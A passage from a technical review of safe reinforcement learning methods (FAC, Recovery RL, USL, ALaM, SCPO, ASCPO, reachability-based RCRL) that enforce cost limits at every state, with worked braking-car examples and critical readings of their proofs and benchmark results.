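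The error in the proof is in Lemma 10, which takes a function that is jointly convex in two variables and minimises it over one of them. The result is convex in the other variable, but the lemma states that it is concave. For example, minimising x² + y² over y leaves x². The proof later uses the claimed concavity to show that the value at the average state is at least the average of the values, but this inequality is reversed for convex functions.

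The multipliers themselves give the correct direction. Ma and colleagues minimise

−(reward) + λ(s) × (expected future cost − d)

averaged over starts, and choose the multipliers that make this minimum as large as possible. A function λ(s) can be constant, in which case the expression is the same as with a single multiplier. Allowing other functions can only raise the maximum. Under the theorem's own conditions, this maximum equals minus the best reward, so the best state-wise reward is no higher than the best average one. The added flexibility is in how the algorithm can penalise policies, and it does not make any new policies available.

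The state-wise problem could allow more reward in one case, when some starts are infeasible. It exempts those starts, while the average constraint includes their costs and may leave no admissible policy. But this case cannot justify the theorem's conclusion about reward, because that conclusion assumes that from each state some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, so no start is infeasible.

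Ma and colleagues' experiments also don't settle whether the stricter problem has a higher optimum. Their algorithm got more reward than CPO and the two Lagrangian methods on all three tasks with a speed limit, and less than all of them on both navigation tasks. A trained policy may get more reward because its algorithm found a better solution to its own problem, or because the other algorithms ended up far from the best solutions to theirs.

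## Learning a limit on expected future cost at every state

A model-free agent can learn an estimate of the expected future cost Q_c and try to keep it at or below a limit in every state it visits, although it cannot calculate whether a collision is already certain. When the estimate is too high, an algorithm can raise the penalty in that state, switch to a second policy, or adjust the proposed action.

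### Estimating Q_c from samples

The estimate usually comes from a neural network that takes a state and an action as input. The agent stores each transition in a replay buffer, draws random batches from it, and changes the network's weights to reduce

( Q_c(s, a) − [ c + γQ_c(s′, a′) ] )²

The expression in square brackets is the target. The action a′ is the one the current policy would take in s′, so transitions recorded under older policies remain useful. Most implementations compute the target with a slowly changing copy of the network, because otherwise every update would also move the target.

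Suppose the braking car starts 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and brakes fully, and every estimate is 0 at first. The first run ends in a collision at step 20 and changes only the estimate for that step. Once that estimate is close to 1, the discounted target for step 19 is 0.99. Further updates raise the earlier estimates in the same way, one step at a time, until the estimate at the start is close to 0.82. A classifier trained to label single steps as safe or unsafe would not warn of the collision this early. For this reason, *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains its estimate by the recursion, with a discount factor that limits how far back a failure counts.

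Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use a slightly different target,

c + (1 − c)γQ_c(s′, a′)

which ignores everything after the first violation. If a robot enters a forbidden area and stays there for 50 steps, the ordinary Q_c on entry is about 39.5, while this version is 1. Without discounting, it would equal the probability of any violation in the rest of the run. Zhang and colleagues keep this target in their own implementation of Recovery RL, even though their runs continue after a violation, because the upper bound of 1 limits overestimation.

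The network can learn about danger only from data that contains violations, whichever target it uses. The agent in *Learning to be Safe* has to explore unsafe actions during pre-training, before it learns new tasks. Zhang and colleagues accept violations throughout training and aim only for a safe final policy.

### A multiplier for every state

An episodic constraint needs one multiplier. A limit at every state needs one per state, and no program can store a separate number for each point of a continuous state space. Ma and colleagues therefore train a neural network that outputs λ(s) for any state. Their algorithm, Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), adjusts the policy to increase

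Q(s, a) − λ(s)( Q_c(s, a) − d )

and adjusts the multiplier network to raise λ(s) where Q_c exceeds d and lower it where Q_c is below d. Their constraint formally covers starting states, but the algorithm draws its states from the replay buffer. In practice it penalises excess cost at every kind of state the agent has visited.

For example, suppose that driving past a blind crossing at u m/s earns a reward of 0.1u and has an expected future cost of 0.001u², and that the limit is 0.1. The best speed within the limit is 10 m/s. Near that speed, each extra m/s adds 0.1 to the reward and about 0.02 to the expected cost, so the policy settles there when the multiplier λ is 0.1/0.02 = 5. If the road is open and even top speed keeps the expected cost below 0.1, λ falls to 0. If fog makes the expected cost at least 0.3 at any speed, the cost exceeds the limit by at least 0.2 at every update and λ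 keeps growing.

Ma and colleagues use this pattern to identify infeasible states. A multiplier of zero indicates a state inside the feasible region, a finite one a state on its boundary, and an infinite one a state from which no policy can comply. Because a multiplier cannot become infinite in finite training time, they classify a state as infeasible when its multiplier exceeds a threshold. This threshold is the average size of the gradient of expected reward divided by that of expected cost, and is 2 in their navigation tasks. The test is rough. If the average ratio were 2, the crossing, with its multiplier of 5, would count as infeasible, although any speed up to 10 m/s complies.

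In one recorded run, a robot's multiplier rose above 2 when it faced a moving block. The robot turned round and waited. The multiplier fell as the block moved away, and reached zero when the way to the goal was clear. A single run cannot confirm that the first state was infeasible, because infeasibility under the paper's definition depends on the lowest expected cost any policy could achieve.

They prefer λ to Q_c as an indicator because a Q_c above the limit may only mean that the policy needs improvement. But λ also keeps rising as long as the agent has not found a policy that meets the limit. Each update to λ also depends on an estimate of Q_c, so λ accumulates the errors in those estimates.

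Ma and colleagues tested FAC with d = 10 on two Safety Gym tasks and called a run dangerous if more than 10% of its steps were unsafe.

| Method | Point-Button: return | Unsafe steps | Dangerous runs in 100 | Car-Goal: return | Unsafe steps | Dangerous runs in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
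| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

PPO-Lagrangian keeps its mean rate on Car-Goal below the 10% limit, yet nearly half its runs exceed that limit. FAC has far fewer such runs, but its mean is also well below the limit. An episodic method with a tighter budget might have achieved something similar, but the experiments do not include one. FAC also reuses old data, while the other three methods learn only from fresh runs, so the multiplier network may not account for the whole difference.

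### A second policy that takes over

Recovery RL trains a task policy on the reward alone and a recovery policy to minimize Q_c. At each step the task policy proposes an action. If the estimated Q_c of that action is within the limit, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. Thananjeyan and colleagues state the limit for the start of a run, but this check applies it at every visited state.

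Here Q_c describes the two policies acting together, and this determines when the recovery policy takes over. Suppose the car coasts at 20 m/s and the recovery policy has learned to brake fully. At 42 m, coasting for one more step leaves the 40 m needed to stop, so Q_c is 0. At 40 m, coasting would make a collision certain, and Q_c would be about 0.72. With a perfect estimate and a limit of 0.1, the recovery policy takes over at 40 m, the boundary of the feasible set. If it had learned to brake at only 2.5 m/s², it would have to take over at 80 m.

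At the blind crossing, the task policy may propose 20 m/s, which has an expected cost of 0.4. The recovery policy then stops the car because stopping minimizes the expected cost, even though slowing to 10 m/s would also meet the limit.

The task policy must then learn that proposing 20 m/s leads to a stop. If the replay buffer recorded the stop as the action, the task policy would learn what stopping does and might keep proposing 20 m/s. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action with the observed outcome, which makes the recovery policy part of the environment from the task policy's perspective. When they trained without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task. GUARDIAN instead stores the executed action.

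Before the agent starts on the task, the estimate and the recovery policy are trained on recorded violations. In the navigation tasks, these recordings came from steering the agent toward the nearest obstacle. In a task where an arm lifts a block out of a group, they came from adding noise to the arm's movements near the target. Leaving out this pre-training made performance on the block task much worse, while keeping it but stopping all later updates to the estimate and recovery policy reduced performance much less. Pre-training for that task normally used 20,000 recorded transitions, but 1,000 were enough.

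Recovery RL was compared with five other safe methods on six simulated tasks, using ten training runs for each. The score was (successes + 1) / (violations + 1). Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method on these tasks. It scored about 3 times higher on a surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, though with only three training runs. Quite different records can get the same score. For example, 99 successes with 4 violations gives 100/5 = 20, and 19 successes with no violations gives 20/1 = 20.

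The recovery policy can be model-free or plan with a learned model of the environment. In simulation, both versions did well in navigation, but the model-free version did much worse in the two block-lifting tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the estimated risk. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The danger had been detected in those cases, but the switch came too late or the recovery policy could not avoid the violation.

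### Correcting the proposed action

The Unrolling Safety Layer, or USL, which Zhang and colleagues propose, combines a penalty during training with a correction before each action. The policy first learns to maximise

Q(s, a) − κ · max( 0, Q_c(s, a) − δ )

with a fixed weight κ = 5 in every state. Unlike a fixed penalty on all cost, this one applies only to the excess, so a large weight need not distort the solution. In the earlier problem of minimising cos x with sin x at most 0.6, no weight on sin x gave the right answer. With a penalty on the excess of sin x over 0.6, every weight above 2 does.

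Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalty has the same solution as the method with one multiplier per state if κ is at least the largest multiplier. At the crossing, κ = 5 is just enough. If the reward doubled to 0.2u, the multiplier would have to be 10, and with κ = 5 the policy would drive at 20 m/s, where the expected cost is 0.4, four times the limit. The designer still has to match κ to the scale of the reward, though choosing a value that is too large does less harm. In a state where no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier grows without bound, so no finite κ is large enough.

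Before the agent acts, the layer adjusts any action whose estimated Q_c exceeds δ by repeating

a ← a − (0.05/Z) · ∂Q_c(s, a)/∂a

Z is the largest absolute component of the gradient, so each step changes the component of the action that most affects the cost by 0.05 and the others by less. The layer stops when the estimate is within the limit, or after 20 steps. If an action of 1 means 20 m/s at the crossing, each step lowers the speed by 1 m/s, and the speed reaches 10 m/s after ten steps. The layer stops lowering the speed there, whereas a recovery policy would halt the car.

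The Safety Layer of Dalal and colleagues calculates its correction with a formula, because its model of the next step is linear. Q_c covers many steps and can have any shape, so USL has to search for its correction. The search may end at a local minimum where the cost is still too high. Its reach is also limited, because 20 steps of 0.05 change an action component by at most 1, which is half the full range if actions run from −1 to 1. Training with the penalty is meant to start the search near a good action.

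USL also learns Q_c for a different policy from the one it runs. The target in Zhang and colleagues' algorithm uses the policy network's next action before correction, so Q_c estimates the cost that would follow if the layer corrected only the current action. This estimate is cautious if later corrections reduce cost, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

### The SafeRL-Kit comparison

Zhang and colleagues' toolkit, SafeRL-Kit, implements five safe methods on top of TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The results are a useful historical baseline because the methods share most of their code and settings. The limit was δ = 0.1, each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and each result is the average of five training runs.

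The tasks were SpeedLimit (running with a speed limit), Stabilization (balancing a pole on a cart), PathTracking (flying a quadrotor along a circle inside a boundary), SafetyGym (reaching a goal among hazards), PandaPush (pushing a cube past an obstacle) and SafeDriving (driving in traffic). The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps in tests of the trained policies.

| Task | No constraint | Safety Layer | Recovery RL | One multiplier | One per state (FAC) | USL |
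|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 95.34 | 12.73 | 15.10 | 27.17 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| Stabilization | 12.89 | 6.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| PathTracking | 48.40 | 18.79 | 6.22 | 5.77 | 6.33 | 0.17 |
| SafetyGym | 5.41 | 5.17 | 4.06 | 2.47 | 1.84 | 1.49 |
| PandaPush | 12.56 | 6.28 | 0.66 | 6.28 | 3.48 | 0.17 |
| SafeDriving | 3.81 | 2.59 | 2.83 | 1.85 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

No method reached zero violations on all six tasks. USL reached zero only on Stabilization, although Zhao and colleagues write in their survey that it has zero violations after convergence on various benchmarks.

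Most of the policies also seem to exceed the limit the algorithms were trying to enforce. By the inequality in the previous section, a policy with Q_c ≤ 0.1 at every visited state is unsafe on at most 0.11% of steps in a 1,000-step run and at most 0.30% in a 50-step run. On Stabilization, four methods have rates below both bounds. On the other tasks, only USL's rate of 0.17% on PathTracking and PandaPush is consistent with the limit, and only if the runs were short.

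The method in the one-multiplier column limits the average of Q_c over states from the replay buffer, again to 0.1, rather than setting an episodic budget. Comparing it with FAC therefore shows the effect of letting the multiplier vary between states. On SpeedLimit, this reduces unsafe steps from 27.17% to 1.07%. On PathTracking, the figures are 5.77% for one multiplier and 6.33% for FAC, a difference well within the uncertainty of either. USL clearly does better than both on PathTracking, but on SpeedLimit its confidence interval overlaps with FAC's.

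USL sacrificed little reward for safety on most tasks. On SpeedLimit its return was 966, close to FAC's 979. The unconstrained agent reached 1,382, but only by speeding almost all the time. The exception was SafetyGym, where USL's return was 6.4, against 9.7 for FAC, 12.3 for the single multiplier and 13.7 without a constraint. USL also needed 2.5 milliseconds to choose an action, against 0.5 for either multiplier method, but that still allows 400 decisions a second, which is enough for many robots.

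To find out which part of USL matters, Zhang and colleagues trained it with each part removed:

| Version | SpeedLimit: unsafe steps | Return | PathTracking: unsafe steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and correction | 0.63% | 966 | 0.09% | 242 |
| Penalty only | 5.05% | 1,016 | 0.49% | 242 |
| Correction only | 38.87% | 989 | 0.62% | 212 |
| Neither | 95.34% | 1,382 | 24.20% | 245 |

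Correction alone fails on SpeedLimit because a policy trained only for reward proposes actions too far from any safe one. On PathTracking, the proposed actions are closer to safe ones, and either part of the method on its own brings the violation rate below 1%, but correction alone loses reward. The PathTracking rates for the full method and for no constraint differ from those in the main comparison (0.17% and 48.40%), and the paper does not explain why. In further tests on SpeedLimit, five correction steps were enough for most decisions.

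The penalty alone does much better than FAC on PathTracking and worse on SpeedLimit, so these results do not show that a fixed weight is better than a learned one in general. The settings may also have favoured the fixed weight. κ is 5 from the first update, whereas the single multiplier starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.00001. If the average excess is 1, the multiplier takes 100,000 updates to reach 1.

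SafeRL-Kit tested Recovery RL and the Safety Layer under conditions that differ from those in their original papers. Recovery RL learned its estimate during a warm-up covering the first fifth of training, and the description mentions no recorded violations, which Thananjeyan and colleagues had found very important. The Safety Layer had to fit a linear model to a cost of 0 or 1, whereas Dalal and colleagues had given it quantities such as distance, which change gradually and allow a margin. Zhang and colleagues reasonably wanted to avoid designing costs for each task, but this removed the information the Safety Layer relied on.

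In the supplement, Zhang and colleagues also compare USL with CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on Stabilization, giving the three episodic methods a budget of d = 0. The episodic methods failed to improve or kept violating the constraint, while USL reached zero cost. But USL ran with δ = 0.1, so the methods differed in their limits as well as in their kind of constraint. USL no longer reached zero cost when δ was raised to 1, a limit that permits a single certain violation, even an immediate one.

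### Why multiplier networks oscillate

Like the single multiplier of an episodic method, λ(s) lags behind the policy, so the agent swings between taking risks and being too cautious. Ma and colleagues reduce this by updating the multiplier less often than the policy and by not training it until the expected cost is near its limit, but they acknowledge that oscillation remains. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FAC was particularly sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate.

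A network makes the problem worse because all states share its weights. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, describes two ways this happens. Raising the multiplier at a dangerous state also raises the multipliers at similar, safe states. And when the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, updates from other states can erase the penalty there.

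A network with a single weight w shows the first effect. Let λ = w at a dangerous state and λ = 0.8w at a safe neighbour, with excess costs of 1 and −0.1. Gradient ascent changes w in proportion to 1 × 1 + (−0.1) × 0.8 = 0.92. The neighbour's multiplier therefore rises in proportion to 0.8 × 0.92 ≈ 0.74, although its negative excess cost would lower it if it were updated separately.

The paper's method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a quadratic penalty, so the weight on cost when the policy is updated becomes

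max( 0, λ(s) + ρF(s) )

where F(s) is the expected future cost minus the limit and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ(s) = 1, ρ = 5 and F(s) = 0.4, the weight is 3 at once. When the excess disappears, it returns to 1 without waiting for the network. The term ρF(s) works like the proportional term in PID control. The algorithm raises ρ by 1% whenever violations remain large relative to 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

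ALaM also fits the new multipliers by regression. It calculates max( 0, λ(s) + ρF(s) ) for a batch of states and trains the network to reproduce these values by least squares. The first regression step moves the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, except at states where the target is cut off at 0. The methods differ because regression takes several small steps toward fixed targets. If two states need different multipliers, repeated fitting can separate them when the network is flexible enough, but the network with one weight could not do so however long it trained.

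The paper proves that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that any limit of the policies is also optimal. The proof assumes that expected reward is concave in the policy and expected cost is convex, that the networks can represent every function exactly, and that each policy update finds the true optimum. None of these assumptions holds in general for deep reinforcement learning. The proof also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists, so it does not cover starting states from which no policy can satisfy the constraint.

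With the theory's limit of zero, F(s) could never be negative, so the targets could never fall below the current multipliers. The experiments use a limit of 0.1 to prevent excessive caution, which also allows the multipliers to decrease.

The experiments cover eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which simulated robots must keep to speed limits, reach goals, circle within bounds or press buttons among hazards. Each method had five training runs of 4 million steps. ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost among eight methods, including FAC, a single multiplier and PID control, all rebuilt on the same base algorithm. On two tasks shown in detail, FAC's reward and cost fluctuated severely while ALaM's stayed steady. Replacing the regression with gradient ascent increased the oscillation, which supports the claim that the quadratic penalty alone is not enough.

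The overall scores rescale the costs in each task so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For example, costs of 1, 2 and 50 would become 0, 0.02 and 1. A good score therefore shows that a method was safer than others, not that it met the limit. The comparison also leaves out USL, whose fixed penalty avoids multiplier oscillation.

Maps of λ(s) give more direct evidence that the network had learned about future danger. ALaM's multipliers rose around each obstacle as the robot's speed increased, as expected if a faster robot needs more room to stop. They fell inside the obstacles, because a faster robot leaves sooner and incurs less cost. FAC's multipliers were high almost everywhere at high speed.

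### What errors in Q_c do to a guarantee

All of these methods enforce the limit δ on an estimate of Q_c. If the estimate can be wrong by up to e, this guarantees only that the true Q_c is at most δ + e. To guarantee that the true Q_c is at most δ, the algorithm would have to keep the estimate at or below δ − e, which allows no estimated cost once e reaches δ.

Small errors in the recursion can add up to large errors in the estimate. If Q_c(s, a) differs from the expected value of its target by at most b at every state and action, its error can be as large as b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, using this bound to guarantee an error below 0.1 requires b to be below 0.001. Tests on sampled transitions cannot establish that the difference is this small everywhere in a continuous state space.

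The guarantees therefore depend on the accuracy of the learned cost estimate. Thananjeyan and colleagues say that their switch keeps the agent away from danger if the estimate is correct and the recovery policy lowers it, and they leave formal guarantees to future work. Zhao and colleagues note that a formal guarantee for USL would require a perfect Q_c, which is hard to prove.

Searching for an acceptable action can make the errors more harmful, because the search tends to select actions whose cost the network underestimates. Suppose every available action has a true Q_c of 0.2, the limit is 0.1, and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 0.15 too high or too low. A single action passes the check half the time. If the agent may try ten actions, at least one passes 99.9% of the time, although all ten exceed the limit. USL's corrections follow the gradient instead of drawing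 new actions, but they can also end at an action that looks safe only because of an error.

One remedy is to bias the estimate upward. ALaM trains two networks for Q_c and uses the larger value. Conservative Safety Critics, a method that Zhao and colleagues describe, deliberately overestimates future cost and draws new actions until the estimate for one is within the limit. Overestimation makes the agent more cautious. If the estimate were more than 0.1 too high everywhere, even an action with no expected future cost would exceed a limit of 0.1.

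More training may not remove the most important errors in the cost estimate. A car that has learned to brake early seldom gets within 41 m of the obstacle at 20 m/s, so it collects few new transitions near the boundary where stopping becomes impossible. The estimate there depends on old data and on generalisation from other states, and a small error can make the car brake too late.

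## Learning a limit on the worst violation along a trajectory

Q_c adds up future costs, so many small violations can have the same value as one large one. Limiting the worst violation in a run requires a constraint on the maximum cost instead. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate sums, so some methods rewrite the maximum as a sum that existing algorithms can handle. Reachability methods keep the maximum and change the recursion from which the agent learns.

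### Charging only for increases

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, add the highest cost so far, M, to the state. At each step the agent pays only the amount by which the new cost exceeds M:

D = max( c − M, 0 )

M then rises by D. For a run with costs of 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5:

| Step | Cost c | Highest cost so far, M | Increase D |
|---|---|---|---|
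| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The increases add up to 0.5, which is the maximum. M has to be part of the state because a cost of 0.2 adds 0.1 to the sum if M is 0.1 but nothing if M is 0.4. The sum also has to be undiscounted, because with γ = 0.99 an increase of 0.3 at step 500 would count for only 0.002.

The algorithm, SCPO, maximises reward subject to

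E[ D₀ + D₁ + D₂ + … ] ≤ w

This limits only the expected maximum violation, so runs with small violations can still offset runs with large ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations therefore remain possible after training.

They present this constraint as a rewriting of their "state-wise" constraint, E[cₜ] ≤ w for every step, but it is stricter because the expected maximum is at least as large as the expected cost of any single step. If each of 100 steps independently has a 1% chance of costing 1 and otherwise costs 0, the expected cost of every step is 0.01, but the expected maximum is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

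When costs are 0 or 1, M is 1 if a violation has occurred and 0 otherwise, so the expected maximum is the probability of at least one violation during the run. SCPO's constraint is then a joint chance constraint with ξ = w. But M stays at 1 after the first violation, however many follow, so the constraint gives a robot that has entered a forbidden area no incentive to leave.

SCPO updates the policy within a trust region, as CPO does. For an exact update, Zhao and colleagues prove that

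new expected maximum ≤ current expected maximum + predicted change + √(2κ) · H · A

Here H is the number of steps in a run, κ is again the size of the trust region, and A is the largest change at any state in expected future increases from letting the new policy choose one action. The exact algorithm accepts a policy only if the right-hand side is at most w, so the new policy's expected maximum is also at most w. With H = 1,000 and κ = 0.01, the last term is about 141 times A. If costs are 0 or 1, this term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible maximum, once A is above about 0.007.

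The practical algorithm uses approximations. If no policy appears to satisfy the limit, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. On a task with eight hazards, Zhao and colleagues tracked the true expected maximum during training and found values between 0.01 and 0.05, above the limit of 0. The estimated bound was still close to the true value, differing by about 0.001 after the early stages.

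Learning to predict future increases in a run's highest cost so far is harder than learning to predict future costs. Once the highest cost of the run has occurred, every later increase is 0, so most training targets are 0. Zhao and colleagues discard zero targets until there are as many zero as non-zero targets. On a drone task, this produced higher rewards and costs near zero, whereas repeating the non-zero targets did not help.

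The SCPO experiments, now a historical baseline, cover 14 tasks in which simulated robots reach a goal past hazards or pillars. They compare SCPO with unconstrained TRPO and seven safe methods, including CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and versions of FAC and USL, all with a cost limit of 0. On two tasks with legged robots and eight hazards each, only SCPO brought the cost close to zero. On a humanoid task, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several other methods, because it took longer routes around the hazards.

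When the limit is zero, limiting the maximum allows exactly the same policies as limiting the total. The advantage that Zhao and colleagues attribute to limiting the maximum must therefore come from how the algorithms learn, and these experiments cannot show that one safety requirement is better than the other.

### From the average run to most runs

To limit more than the average, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, also penalise variation between runs. If m is the highest cost in a run, their constraint is

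E[ m ] + k · Var( m ) ≤ w

where k is a fixed weight. A standard result, Cantelli's inequality, shows why this gives a high-probability bound. The probability that m exceeds its mean by more than x is at most Var(m) / (Var(m) + x²). Setting x = k · Var(m) makes this 1 / (1 + k² · Var(m)). If no policy has a variance below ψ, then m is at most w with a probability of at least

1 − 1 / (1 + k²ψ)

For example, suppose a robot's highest contact force has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5. With k = 6, the robot satisfies a limit of 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5. If ψ is 0.5, the formula guarantees that at least about 95% of runs stay within that limit. If ψ is 0.1, the guarantee falls to about 78%.

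The paper describes this guarantee as free of assumptions about how the environment works, but it requires ψ to be positive. A policy that never incurs a cost has a maximum of 0 in every run, so the variance of that maximum is 0. If such a policy exists, ψ = 0 and the guaranteed probability is also 0. If ψ is positive, no policy can meet a limit of w = 0, because the mean is at least 0 and the variance term is positive. All the experiments set the limit to 0, so the theorem does not cover them.

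Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would avoid this assumption. By the same inequality, if the mean plus 4.4 standard deviations is at most w, then at least 95% of runs stay within w, no matter how small the variance can be.

The algorithm, ASCPO, also has to predict a new policy's variance from runs of the old one. Zhao and colleagues split the variance into the average spread among runs from the same start and the spread between the averages of different starts. They derive a bound for each part, but both bounds contain maxima over all states, which are hard to estimate from samples. In practice, they replace some terms with manually tuned constants and some maxima with averages. The resulting algorithm discourages variation between runs, but the proved guarantee no longer applies to it.

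Their comparison, also no longer current, covers 19 tasks, seven kinds of robot and 12 algorithms. After 6 million training steps, they tested some of the policies on four tasks, collecting 30,000 steps for each of three random seeds. ASCPO had the lowest mean cost per episode, and its highest episode costs were also low. PCPO, a variant of CPO, had a lower cost per step than ASCPO on a drone task with eight hazards, but its reward rose slowly and unsteadily.

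ASCPO also led by a wide margin on an overall score that averages three ratios: a method's reward divided by TRPO's, TRPO's cost per episode divided by the method's, and TRPO's cost per step divided by the method's. This score exaggerates small differences in cost between very safe policies. If TRPO's cost is 10, lowering a method's cost from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the cost ratio from 100 to 200, whereas doubling a reward equal to TRPO's raises the reward ratio only from 1 to 2.

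### The reachability equation

Reachability methods learn the worst future violation V_h directly. The largest value of h along a trajectory is either its value now or the largest value from the next state onward. For a policy with only one possible next state s′, this gives

V_h(s) = max( h(s), max( h(s₁), h(s₂), … ) ) = max( h(s), V_h(s′) )

Yu and colleagues prove that this holds for every policy. They build on a 2019 paper by Fisac and colleagues, which uses the equation for the safest possible policy:

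V*(s) = max( h(s), min over actions of V*(s′) )

Solving this equation gives the largest feasible set, but the corresponding policy always chooses the safest action and ignores reward. A policy that also pursues reward can be evaluated with the version of the equation that holds for any policy.

A braking car shows how the values spread. To keep the example short, let each step last one second. The car is 8 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 10 m, so in a simulation that lets it pass through the obstacle it stops 2 m beyond the near face. The first estimates are simply h, and each sweep updates every state from the estimates before it:

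| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | h = −x | After one sweep | After two sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | −8 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The 2 m overlap moves back one step per sweep. After two sweeps, the car's starting state has a positive value, even though the car is still 8 m away and hasn't yet violated the constraint.

### Why the equation needs discounting

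This calculation worked because the first estimates were not too high. If every estimate had started at 10, each sweep would have taken the larger of h and 10, and the estimates would have stayed at 10. Any constant at least as large as the highest h satisfies the equation everywhere, so the equation does not determine the right answer. A neural network starts with arbitrary estimates, and some of them will be too high.

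Yu and colleagues therefore use the discounted version from Fisac and colleagues:

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ · max( h(s), V(s′) )

If two estimates of V(s′) differ by some amount, the two maxima differ by at most that amount, and multiplying by γ makes the difference smaller. Each sweep over all states therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to the same solution from any starting point. With γ = 0.9, an initial estimate of 10 for the stopped car falls to 9.2, then 8.48, and then approaches 2.

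The discounted value is never above the true worst violation and is often below it, because each step mixes in the current value of h, which is negative while the car is safe. With γ = 0.9, the values in the example are 2 when the car has stopped, 1.75 one second earlier and 0.78 at the start. If the car had coasted from 18 m during the previous second, the discounted value at 18 m would be −1.10, so that state would count as feasible for this policy even though the policy always ends in a collision.

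A larger γ reduces the error but doesn't remove it. For the car in the earlier sections, braking fully from 20 m/s, with 0.1 s steps and γ = 0.99, the discounted value reaches 0 at about 35 m instead of 40 m. A car at 36 m would count as feasible but still hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. With γ = 0.999, the boundary is at about 39.5 m, but the value converges more slowly. A designer can also add a safety margin to h.

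### Reward inside the feasible set, least violation outside

Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), the method of Yu and colleagues, maximises reward from feasible starts while keeping V_h at or below 0, and minimises V_h from all other starts. The difficulty is that the algorithm does not know in advance which starts are feasible. It therefore trains a multiplier network, as FAC does, and adjusts the policy to minimise the average over starting states of

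−V(s) + λ(s)V_h(s)

In infeasible states λ(s) again keeps rising, here up to a cap, so the violation dominates the reward. Yu and colleagues prove that the solution of the capped problem approaches that of the original as the cap grows, provided both solutions are unique. With a finite cap, a large enough gain in reward can still outweigh the violation. For example, if the cap is 100 and h is measured in metres, the agent will accept an extra metre of overlap for any gain in reward above 100.

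Because h varies with distance, V_h is informative even before the first accident, when a binary cost would still be 0 at every step.

Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy if the value estimates change fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and they acknowledge that its conditions are too strict for practical training with neural networks to meet.

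The 2022 experiments with RCRL are a historical baseline, but the first is still useful because it has a known answer. A point moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 0.5, and both its position and its velocity must stay between −5 and 5. A point moving toward the edge at speed v needs a distance of v² to stop. RCRL learned a feasible set that closely matched the numerical solution, while a predictive controller using a control barrier function found a smaller set.

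A control barrier function limits how fast the agent may approach danger. In the version that Yu and colleagues test, the rate of change of h must be at most −μh, where μ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. For the braking car, this means v ≤ μx. With μ = 0.25, the car must keep 80 m away at 20 m/s, though 40 m would be enough, and 20 m away at 5 m/s, though 2.5 m would be enough. A larger μ allows closer approaches at low speed, but at high speed it can require more braking than the car is capable of.

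In the second experiment, a quadrotor had to follow a circle while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5, even though parts of the circle lay outside that band. Across five training runs, RCRL learned to follow the circle accurately inside the band, with no violations by the end of training. The barrier method also avoided violations, but its quadrotor only flew horizontally. The quadrotors trained with a Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty earned higher rewards because they kept leaving the band.

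The third experiment used three Safety Gym tasks in which the robots received simulated lidar readings instead of the exact state. RCRL had the lowest violation rates, and its returns were comparable to or better than those of the barrier-based methods. However, it violated the constraint more often early in training, because it explores the boundary of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it. Yu and colleagues therefore limit their safety claim to the converged policy.

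### Expanding the feasible set round by round

A multiplier has to keep up with a changing policy. Feasible policy iteration avoids this problem by using the current policy's feasible set as a rule for the next policy. Written in terms of V_h, each round has three parts:

1. Calculate the current policy's worst future violation from every state, which gives its feasible set.
2. At each state inside this set, choose the action with the highest expected reward among those that lead to another state in the set.
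3. At each state outside it, choose the action that leads to the lowest worst violation.

If these calculations are exact and each action has one outcome, the feasible set cannot shrink. From any feasible state, the old policy's action leads to a feasible state, so the rule permits at least one action, and every action it permits keeps the agent in the set.

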